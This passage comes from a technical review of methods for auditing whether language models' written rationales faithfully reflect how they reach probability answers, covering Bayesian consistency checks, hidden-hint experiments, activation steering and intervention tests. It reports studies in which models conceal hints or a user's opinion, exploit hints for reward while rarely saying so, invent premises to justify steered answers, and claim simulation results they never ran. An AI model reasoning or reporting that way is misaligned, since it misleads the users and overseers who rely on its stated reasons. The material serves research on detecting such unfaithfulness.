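The independence assumption can explain the whole gap. Of the 1,000 projects used earlier, 120 that shipped and 160 that slipped had lost a lead engineer. Under independence, 72 of those that shipped and 32 of those that slipped also had a good beta, so the answer is 72 out of 104, or 69%. If the true counts were 60 and 49, the answer would be 60 out of 109, or 55%, and every number in the rationale would still be correct.

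Evidence often overlaps because several signs reflect one underlying condition. Suppose that 80% of projects that ship have a healthy team, compared with 40% of those that slip, and that a good beta and a punctual milestone each occur in 90% of healthy teams and 10% of others. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.76. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.10, but the correct combined ratio is 1.97, because the second sign adds little information once the first is known. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that can build two models from the same factors. One treats the factors as independent given the outcome, and the other inserts hidden variables like "healthy team" between the outcome and the factors. An auditor who runs both can see how much of a mismatch depends on the independence assumption.

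*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) classifies conflicts between reasoning and answers. One type is "reasoning reversal", in which the answer differs from the conclusion reached in the reasoning. A check on the direction of the argument would miss the project's gap between 55% and 69%, because both figures favour shipping and the conflict appears only when someone does the calculation.

### Whether 55% is out of line

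The 69% comes from treating the rationale's numbers as exact. If "six in ten", "twice" and "three times" are rounded impressions, nearby values would fit the text equally well. An auditor might allow a base rate of 50% to 65% and likelihood ratios of 1/3 to 2/3 for the departure and 2 to 4 for the beta.

| | Lowest | As written | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1.5 | 1.86 |
| Departure | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1.5 |
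| Beta | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Posterior odds | 0.67 | 2.25 | 4.95 |
| Probability of shipping | 40% | 69% | 83% |

The stated 55% is well inside this range, so it is not an anomaly, though it is towards the low end. If all values within each range are equally likely on a log-odds scale, about one combination in eight gives 55% or less.

Rounding is a less plausible explanation for the mismatch when the ranges are narrower. Suppose ordinary rounding means that "six in ten" covers 55% to 65%, "twice" covers 1.5 to 2.5 and "three times" covers 2.5 to 3.5. The lowest possible result is then 55%, which requires all three numbers to be off in the direction that lowers the result. If the numbers came from the company's records, rounding could not explain the mismatch. The auditor therefore has to choose the ranges, like the tolerance, before seeing the stated answer.

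The stated answer may be rounded too. Petridis and colleagues point out that a model may express only a few distinct probabilities, which makes some error unavoidable even if the model is consistent.

### Hiding the answer from the translator

A translator who knows the stated answer can always add a premise that produces it, as in the earlier example with a factor of about 0.54. The translator must therefore work without seeing that answer.

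Deleting the last line of the reply may not hide the answer from the translator, because the chain of thought may also state it, as in "so the reasons nearly cancel, leaving about 55%". The auditor can replace the figure with a blank and keep the other words, since the translation needs "nearly cancel", which is a claim about how strong the reasons are. Using a different language model as the translator also helps, because the model that wrote the rationale can work out its own likely answer from the question.

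The auditor should save the finished translation before revealing the answer. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football forecasts, used a similar method on 1,456 forecast rationales. A language model labelled the kinds of evidence mentioned in each rationale without seeing the match results, the forecasts' accuracy or the names of the models that wrote them. The researchers kept the labelling model's raw replies because a model's output can vary between runs even at its least random setting.

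Blinding the translator to the answer prevents it from fitting the translation to that answer, but the translation can still be inaccurate. A second language model may not catch the errors. Kim and colleagues used one as a judge, and it failed to detect the premises that DeepSeek-R1 had mistranslated in their logic problems.

### How much a mismatch should change an auditor's mind

Whether a mismatch indicates unfaithfulness depends on how often faithful rationales produce one too. With U for "the rationale is unfaithful" and M for "there is a mismatch", Bayes' rule gives:

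P(U | M) = P(M | U) P(U) / [P(M | U) P(U) + P(M | not U) P(not U)]

Suppose that 20% of rationales are unfaithful, and that mismatches occur in 60% of the unfaithful ones and 25% of the faithful ones. Of 1,000 rationales, 200 would be unfaithful, with 120 mismatches, and 800 would be faithful, with 200 mismatches. A rationale with a mismatch therefore has a 120 / 320 = 37.5% chance of being unfaithful. This is nearly twice the initial 20%, but the rationale is still more likely to be faithful.

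| Illustrative case | Mismatches among unfaithful | Mismatches among faithful | Likelihood ratio | Unfaithful, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough audit | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 37.5% |
| Fewer false mismatches | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Wider tolerance | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |

Cutting false mismatches from 25% to 5% raises the figure to 75%, provided the audit still detects 60% of the unfaithful rationales. Better translation could achieve this. A wider tolerance removes false mismatches, but it removes real ones too, as in the bottom row.

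In the rough audit, about 12% of the rationales that match are unfaithful (80 of 680), compared with 20% of all rationales. With fewer false mismatches, the share falls to 9.5% (80 of 840). Reducing false mismatches therefore mainly makes a mismatch more informative.

### Measuring the false mismatches

The rate of false mismatches in a new audit isn't known in advance, but the auditor can estimate it with *planted rationales*. A program generates a small probabilistic model, computes its answer and produces a prose description of the reasons, which is true to the model by construction. The auditor mixes these descriptions with real rationales and translates them all in the same way. Every mismatch among the planted rationales is false, caused by the translation or by the numbers assigned to words.

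A small number of planted texts gives only a rough estimate of the mismatch rate. If 5 of 100 produce a mismatch, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that a mismatch indicates unfaithfulness could be from 58% to 88%. Planted texts may also be easier to translate than real ones, especially if they all follow one template, which would make the estimated mismatch rate too low.

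Using several translators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each translator produces a false mismatch on 10% of rationales. If three translators err independently and the auditor requires a mismatch from at least two, the false mismatch rate falls to 2.8%. If they all misread the same sentences, it stays at 10%. Three runs of one language model are closer to sharing the same errors than to erring independently, so the auditor should use different models or include a person.

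An audit should report the result of each translation separately instead of averaging them. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a method that has a language model write several formal models from one informal description, then averages their predictions, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. Averaging is sensible for making a prediction, but in an audit it can hide a mismatch. If two translations of the project rationale gave 40% and 70%, their average would be 55%, which matches the stated answer even though neither translation does.

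To check for sampling variation, the auditor can keep the chain of thought fixed and ask for the final probability again. Suppose the language model originally answered 55% and the executable model gives 69%. If 20 new replies average 66% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average is about 1.8 points. The average is close to 69%, so the original 55% was probably a low draw. If the replies average 55%, sampling variation doesn't explain the gap. When the rationale came after the answer, the auditor has to repeat the question without the rationale. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that repeated judgements vary most when their average is near the middle of the scale, so a fixed tolerance of five points is stricter for an answer of 55% than for one of 95%.

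### When the model combines evidence badly

A language model may start with the right numbers and still get the wrong result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with invented laboratory problems. Each prompt described eight classes of protein, the prior probability of each class, and the probability of each test result for each class. The model received results from up to six experiments and had to state the probability of each class. A program computed the correct probabilities.

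All five models that answered without extended reasoning diverged widely from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. They also chose less useful experiments and ended up assigning the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the exact program did. The three models with a reasoning mode gave nearly exact answers when it was switched on, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

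Filbry and colleagues' second test is closer to the audit. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, they multiplied together the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal, then compared the result with the model's overall probabilities. Models without reasoning again failed to stay consistent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

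An auditor can investigate a mismatch by giving the model its own base rate and ratios, along with a tool for running code, and asking for the result. If the answer changes to 69%, the model probably combined the evidence badly the first time. If it stays at 55%, the model may not be treating the evidence as independent, or it may be relying on something outside the rationale.

Models gave some clearly unfaithful rationales on a harder version of the protein problems, which had no exact solution. Without a tool for running code, they recognised that they needed a computer simulation but sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Their stated probabilities were far from the correct ones, so here a mismatch did accompany a false account of how the models reached their answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as the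 researchers' own program, which also estimated the probabilities by simulation.

#### Inconsistency without any hidden influence

The way a model is questioned can also create mismatches. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. They looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that seem fair at the stated probabilities but lose money whatever happens. For instance, if a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50%, bets paying 1 on each outcome would cost 1.10 in total but return at most 1.

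When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. An auditor who collects likelihood ratios in fresh conversations should therefore expect many mismatches even when the rationale is faithful. Asking all the questions in one conversation reduces the mismatches, but the model can then adjust its later numbers to match its earlier ones.

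In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such gaps. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The gap is the difference between the model's last answer and the value that Bayes' theorem gives from the other three. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture.

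The root-mean-square difference between the stated and computed answers, which gives extra weight to large gaps, was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. The prompts did not include anyone's opinion about the outcome. The project's 14-point gap is small by comparison, although these three models are small or older. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models update more consistently, but Atwell and colleagues saw little effect of size among the six models they compared.

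### Influences missing from the reasons

Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user's opinion can be legitimate evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response is not necessarily sycophantic. They therefore compared prompts in which the user expected the outcome with prompts in which a named third party expected it. If the opinion matters only as evidence, its source should make little difference.

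Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third party made some difference for every model. It raised the log-odds of the outcome by 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. If these are natural logarithms, the odds were multiplied by about 1.07 and 3.2, respectively.

But the user's influence did not reliably increase the mismatch. For Mistral 7B, attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party multiplied the odds by about 1.4, while the average gap between stated and computed answers fell slightly, from 0.449 to 0.422. This is because models often respond too weakly to evidence. If a model's own numbers imply 80% and it says 65%, a user who leans the same way as the evidence can push it up to 75%, which is closer to the right result. When models had already responded too strongly, the opinion increased their error.

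This seriously limits the audit, because a concealed influence can turn a mismatch into a match. Comparing the stated answer with the extracted model would not have detected Mistral's bias, but changing the source of the opinion did. In the project example, the same test would attribute the expectation of a delay to the user in one prompt and to a colleague in another, and leave the other facts unchanged.

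#### Choosing which influences to test

An auditor can rarely test every possible influence on an answer, and testing only those the rationale mentions will miss any it conceals. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this practice also rewards concealment. In the paper's setting, a model scores the importance of each factor in a question. The auditor changes some factors, checks how often the answer changes, and penalises the model for the difference between its scores and those results.

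Each test uses only a few changed versions, so random error penalizes even an accurate report somewhat. If the auditor tests factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model can avoid the penalty by reporting that nothing mattered. Zhang and colleagues recommend assigning some tests without regard to the report. With five factors and two tests, spreading a quarter of the testing evenly gives each factor at least a 10% chance of being tested. Changing one factor at a time will still miss influences that work only in combination.

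#### Reasoning that follows the first guess

An initial leaning can also shape an answer without appearing among the reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this across many questions. Anyone who expects further thought to raise an estimate should raise it already, so the initial estimate should not predict the direction of later changes. In probability theory, a sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The researchers fitted a straight line:

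change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts a reasoning step at 80% moves, on average, six percentage points further up (or less far down) than one that starts at 20%.

He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for questions about values. Telling models to think critically barely reduced the score overall.

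A separate model, GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs by reading the text and assigning a probability to each reasoning step. Random errors in reading the initial belief would lower the score, so they cannot explain a positive one. A positive score could come from cautious openings, because a model that starts with "perhaps" and becomes firmer later moves away from the middle whichever way it leans, even if its conclusion is sound. However, the set-ups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts, which counts against this harmless explanation.

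The score measures a tendency across a hundred or more questions, so it can't show that a particular rationale is unfaithful. But it does make it more plausible that a model settled on roughly 55% early and kept to it. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, although DeepSeek-R1 was one of their six models.

### Judging one rationale at a time

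Other researchers ask a language model to judge whether the rationale supports the answer, without extracting a probabilistic model. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this judgement with the answering model's confidence, which comes from the probabilities it gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. The judge is not given the correct answer, and scores the rationale from 0 to 1 on criteria such as grounding, coherence and connection to the chosen answer.

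In one case, a model chose the right answer to a science question with near-perfect confidence, but its rationale included the false claim that bats lay eggs. CoRA trains models to avoid such cases by rewarding correct answers and penalising confidence that exceeds the rationale's score.

The training can reduce the mismatch without making the confidence much more justified. On medical questions, the average gap between confidence and support for Gemma 2 9B fell from 18 points to 6. The judge's average score for its rationales rose from 81% to 94%, but its accuracy rose only from 52% to 56%, and its confidence was still far above that. Confidence and support are also on different scales, since a score of 0.8 for coherence and other qualities is not an 80% probability that the answer is right. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale can appear supportive without reflecting the model's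 internal process.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic methods identify individual unfaithful chains of thought. Two experts labelled 1,183 chains of thought from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and judged 389 (33%) unfaithful. The share was 23% when the answer was right and 52% when it was wrong, so the correctness of an answer is not enough to tell whether the reasoning given for it is faithful.

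The best general method was a language model that judged the whole chain. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful chains it finds, ranged from 42 to 79 out of 100 depending on the model and subject. It usually did worse on chains from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from two smaller open models. Methods that test whether changing the reasoning changes the answer had mixed results. Inserting mistakes worked fairly well in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before.

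The experts based these labels on visible signs in the text, most often skipped steps, rather than on what happened inside the models. A skipped step could equally be an ordinary omission. A judge reads the same text, so the benchmark may favour it over interventions, which measure something the experts could not see. FaithCoT-Bench therefore measures how well a method reproduces the experts' suspicions, and its 33% figure is only a rough guide to the base rate in Bayes' rule.

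Language models are better at the narrower task of spotting an answer that contradicts its reasoning. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that, in a hand-checked sample of 100, a model judging reasoning about images found over 85% of such conflicts, and over 90% of the conflicts it flagged were real. These figures measure only detection, so the auditor still has to find out what caused each conflict.

### No test of the whole chain

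To validate the audit directly, researchers would need free-prose rationales that they already knew to be faithful or unfaithful. They would then translate each one into a probabilistic model and compare its output with the probability the language model stated. A search of preprints found no such study.

Existing work covers parts of this chain. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has a language model and human raters score how well the reasoning behind a forecast fits the forecast, but it doesn't calculate what the reasoning implies. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that nearly all the forecasting-tournament rationales it examined agreed with their forecasts. Only 19% used statistical reasoning, so a translator would have to supply the numbers for most of them. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes passing a language model's output through a Bayesian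 network and concludes that no existing framework provides a principled way to convert that output into a network.

The closest test in which the right answer is known comes from education research. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a small language model to reproduce a statistical model's estimates and explain each one as a sum. A student's chance of going to college might be 0.31, made up of an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong mathematics, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus 0.01 unexplained. A program can check each explanation against the statistical model's own breakdown. On data from a national survey of students, 98.8% of the explanations passed.

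Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. When the statistical model was wrong, the language model reproduced its errors in equally fluent prose. The audit can therefore confirm that an explanation matches the calculation behind it even when that calculation is wrong. But this language model had learned to write its reasons as explicit sums, so the audit required little translation of free prose into numbers, which is the hardest step.

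## Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Suppose the language model in the project example had answered 69% instead of 55%. Its answer would match the extracted model, and an auditor might conclude that it reached 69% by weighing the base rate, the departure and the beta. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a rationale can support an answer without having produced it:

1. Someone who has already chosen an answer and then looks for reasons will mostly pick reasons that support it.
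2. A rationale written this way will therefore tend to imply the stated answer.
3. A rationale that did produce the answer will tend to imply it too.
4. A match is therefore likely in both cases and does little to tell them apart.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) obtained after-the-fact rationales from models in two ways. The first was to tell models the correct answer and ask for convincing reasoning that led to it. The second was to add a user's tentative guess to a question, without asking for a rationale, and keep the cases in which the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one the user had guessed but didn't mention the guess.

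The second premise is strongest for yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, where the reasons only have to favour the right option. A probability of 55% is harder to justify because the reasons have to combine to odds of 1.22 to 1, and a writer who doesn't do the arithmetic can easily miss that figure. But a model that reasons at length can do the arithmetic and could choose its ratios to fit.

How strongly a match supports faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful rationales also match. Suppose, as in the rough audit described earlier, that 20% of rationales are unfaithful and 75% of the faithful ones match.

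| Share of unfaithful rationales that match | Chance that a matching rationale is unfaithful |
|---|---|
| 40% | 12% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 23% |

In the middle row, a match is not evidence for or against faithfulness. In the bottom row, it is slight evidence against faithfulness. This could happen if models that start from an answer carefully fit their reasons to it, while models that reach an answer by weighing the evidence sometimes make mistakes.

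A match is still useful because it rules out the possibility that the stated reasons support a different answer from the one given. It also gives the user figures to check. A project manager can look up how many such projects ship on time and how often their betas go well. If the figures are right and the independence assumption is reasonable, the evidence supports 69%, however the language model arrived at it. The manager still doesn't know what the language model would answer about the next project, because that depends on how it actually reaches its answers.

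Reasons that a model writes after choosing its answer can still be true. Lanham and colleagues note that after-the-fact reasoning can be faithful, and that a model can also reason unfaithfully before it answers. For example, a model might settle on 69% because of the base rate, the departure and the beta, and then report those reasons accurately.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces experiments on hidden influences to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the prompt, for example by giving worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, and the models' answers shifted towards the cue. According to Lanham and colleagues, the chains of thought gave other explanations and did not mention the cue. A probabilistic model extracted from this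 reasoning would probably have matched the answers, since the reasoning supported them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a reasoning model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed rationale is not evidence of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

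Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option for that question. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to that option. The five hints that added text to the question were influential 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

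| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
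| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models disclosed social pressure least often. This matters for an audit because a user's stated opinion is a common influence in ordinary use. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

The large disagreement about the professor shows how much these rates depend on the definition of disclosure. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint in its chain of thought, appear to set it aside and follow it anyway. The rates also depend on the choice of hints. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of them here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit wording. The rates therefore show that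 concealment is common, but an auditor couldn't use any one of them as the share of unfaithful rationales.

An auditor who sees only the final reply has less evidence than one who also sees the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the replies. The gap may partly reflect how short the replies were, since the task was to choose one option. It still matters for leading commercial models, because their raw chains of thought are private.

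It is harder for a model to conceal that it used a hint when it needs the chain of thought to use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models with simple hints and with complex ones that take some working out. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without saying so. Most models followed complex hints without saying so little more often than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed them. A remark such as "I expect a delay" is a simple hint, so the project example is the kind of case where models conceal more.

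### Answers settled before the reasoning

Researchers can sometimes read a model's answer from its internal activity before it writes any reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on questions with two possible answers. They recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers computed inside the network, just before the chain of thought began. For each task, they took the difference between the average activations before a "yes" and the average before a "no". This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and they scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed that way.

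The table shows how well these scores predicted the later answers of Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models. The measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a random question the model answers "yes" has a higher score than a random one it answers "no". Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain of thought | Accuracy with one | AUC before the chain of thought |
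|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the chain of thought made almost no difference to accuracy, and the answer could be predicted from the activations before the model wrote its reasoning. The answer was hardest to predict on the logic task, where the chain of thought improved accuracy most. This suggests that the model worked out more of its answer in writing when the task required it.

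A good prediction doesn't prove that the model had stored an answer. Cox and colleagues found that the directions tended to correspond to general concepts such as "impossible". A model could detect that a sentence is impossible and then use that in its reasoning, without having stored an answer. To test for a causal effect, they *steered* each model by adding the direction to its activations while it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size.

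When steering produced a wrong answer, the chain of thought often went wrong in one of two ways, and the audit would catch only the second. In some cases the model invented a premise to support its new answer, as when a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. An extracted model built on that premise would match the answer. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which would show up as a mismatch. Fact-checking the premises would catch the false claim about Messi, but not a rationale that cited only true facts selected to suit the answer.

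Cox and colleagues steered the models during both the reasoning and the final answer, so some answers may have reversed because the steering affected them directly. They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a function that plays music. A simple classifier predicted the decision from activations before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. This early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

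At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it noted the same problem in its reasoning, then treated the volume function as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steered models often justified the imposed decision in their reasoning instead of resisting it.

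A model's answer can also become fixed partway through its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of long chains of thought. It typically rose sharply at one point, often within a single step, then changed little as the model kept writing. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A translator who works from the whole chain may therefore include many reasons that came too late to affect the answer.

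Having the right information in a model's activations doesn't make its written explanation faithful either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to explain computer code. They also trained the activations over the explanation to encode an automatic checker's verdicts, such as how the running time grows with the length of the input. The activations encoded 98.6% of the verdicts correctly, averaged over 12 kinds. Yet given a program that sorted a list, a model gave the correct running time in a separate label while its prose described adding up the list in a single pass. The researchers had deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so the result doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

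*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary open models. The researchers compared the internal concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. They then measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the shared concepts. A large fall was only 8% more likely than usual when the overlap was high, and some shared concepts that did affect the answer never appeared in the text.

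### Changing the reasons and watching the answer

An intervention tests more directly whether the answer depends on the reasons. Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023, each meant to rule out one way a chain of thought could be unfaithful. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- *Cutting the chain short* or *adding a mistake* shows whether the model had settled its answer regardless of the text. If the answer stays the same, it probably had.
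- *Replacing the chain with dots* shows whether the model benefits merely from having more room to compute. Accuracy did not improve, so extra room alone was not the explanation.
- *Rewording the chain* shows whether the model hides information in its choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is because a more capable model can often answer confidently without the chain of thought.

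Changing an intermediate step can show whether a model uses it, even when the written reasoning looks identical. In the toy problem described earlier (2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19), Wang, Alazali and Zhong replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the result changed. Models trained on data with few errors in the intermediate steps used the new number. Above a certain frequency of such errors, the models mostly did not use it and computed the result from the original expression.

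### Checklists, queries and traces

Interventions on free prose are hard to score because it is often unclear how much an edit should change the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer.

| Benchmark | Structure the model writes | Edit | Answer implied by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
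| RiceChem: grading chemistry answers | A weighted true-or-false checklist with 6 to 8 entries | Flip entries | The recalculated score |
| AVeriTeC: checking factual claims | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 smaller questions | Flip answers | The opposite verdict |
| TabFact: checking statements about a table | A database query | Swap columns or operators | The opposite verdict |
| CRUXEval: predicting a program's output | A trace of the variables over 3 to 15 steps | Change one value | The recalculated output |

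Suppose a checklist awards 3 points for naming the right reaction and 2 for balancing the equation. If the model marks both as true, the implied score is 5. Changing the second entry to false lowers it to 3. The researchers keep the student's answer in the prompt, insert the edited checklist and ask the model for the score again.

Write m for the model's structure, y for its answer and C(m) for the answer that the rule derives from m. An asterisk marks the versions after the edit. Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

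agreement before the edit = share of cases in which y = C(m)

agreement before and after = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

The first measure is a match, in the audit's terms. The second also requires the answer to follow the edit. The audit covered 12 models on all four benchmarks, and the table gives both measures, in that order, for four of the models.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
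|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35%, 27% | 51%, 26% | 20%, 17% | 32%, 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70%, 64% | 81%, 59% | 47%, 35% | 60%, 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85%, 75% | 85%, 50% | 57%, 47% | 66%, 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83%, 70% | 45%, 10% | 66%, 56% | 74%, 16% |

Averaged across all 12 models, the gap between the two measures was around 18 to 23 percentage points on every benchmark except TabFact, where it was smaller. Some drop is inevitable because the second measure gives a model two chances to make a mistake. A model that always used its structure but made random mistakes in 17% of its calculations would fall from 83% to about 69%, so Qwen3 235B's fall to 70% on chemistry grading is not evidence that it ignored the checklist. On the code traces, random mistakes alone would lower its score from 74% to about 55%, but it fell to 16%.

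The likely reason is that the function and its input were still in the prompt, so a model that is good at reading code could work out the output from them and ignore the trace. Models could take a similar shortcut in fact-checking, where they averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist. Chemistry scores are hard to guess without the checklist (27% accuracy), and the strongest models had much smaller gaps on that task. Models relied least on the written structure when they could solve the task without it, which agrees with the results on answers settled in advance.

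#### Moving the calculation to a tool

Some models may have used the edited structure but miscalculated the answer. To test this, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule. Each model had to pass the structure to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the model's answer. In most cases the gap shrank to less than three points.

This recovery has two possible explanations, which the tool test alone can't separate. The tool removes calculation errors, but it also removes the opportunity to answer directly from the prompt. A model that would have ignored the checklist now only has to copy it. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation, but that capable models had bypassed the code traces. The test does show that passing the structure to a program makes the answer depend on that structure, which is the principle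 behind systems that always compute their answers externally.

#### Instructions and training

Telling the models to trust the edited structure, even to treat it as "the ultimate truth", had mixed effects. For Qwen3 8B, the second measure rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

Training the models to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better on some tasks. On chemistry grading, it raised the second measure for Qwen3 8B from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and agreement before the edit from 72% to 93%, but agreement both before and after the edit barely changed, from 31% to 29%. An auditor who looked only at agreement before the edit would have concluded that faithfulness had improved greatly, even though the verdicts depended on the checklist no more than before.

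Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show how these models behave when they reason at length. The researchers used only open models because the test requires control over the intermediate text.

### Whether an edited rationale is a fair test

A model may ignore an edit for a good reason. Lanham and colleagues illustrate the mistake test with a chain of thought that multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and gets 100. A model that answers 120 fails the test, although most users would prefer that answer. Cox and colleagues likewise note that a helpful model has to choose between the right answer and the one that follows from the faulty text. Similarly, in *Breaking the Chain*, a model that disregards a false trace gives the program's correct output.

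Somov and colleagues have some evidence against this defence. They introduced errors into some correct structures and corrected others that the model had got wrong. If the models were rejecting edits for being false, they should have followed the corrections more often than the errors, but in general they followed the errors more often. The comparison isn't perfect, because corrections could only be made on questions where the model had already gone wrong, and the model may treat a correction as false when it contradicts the model's own version.

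One remedy is to give credit for open disagreement. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. If the model later changed its position, the output counted as consistent only if it identified what was wrong with the argument. The study classed 49.7% of outputs from 12 open reasoning models as unfaithful, mostly because the position changed without such an explanation. However, its definition also requires the flawed argument to change the position of either the reasoning or the answer, so a model that spotted the flaw at once and kept its original view throughout would fail.

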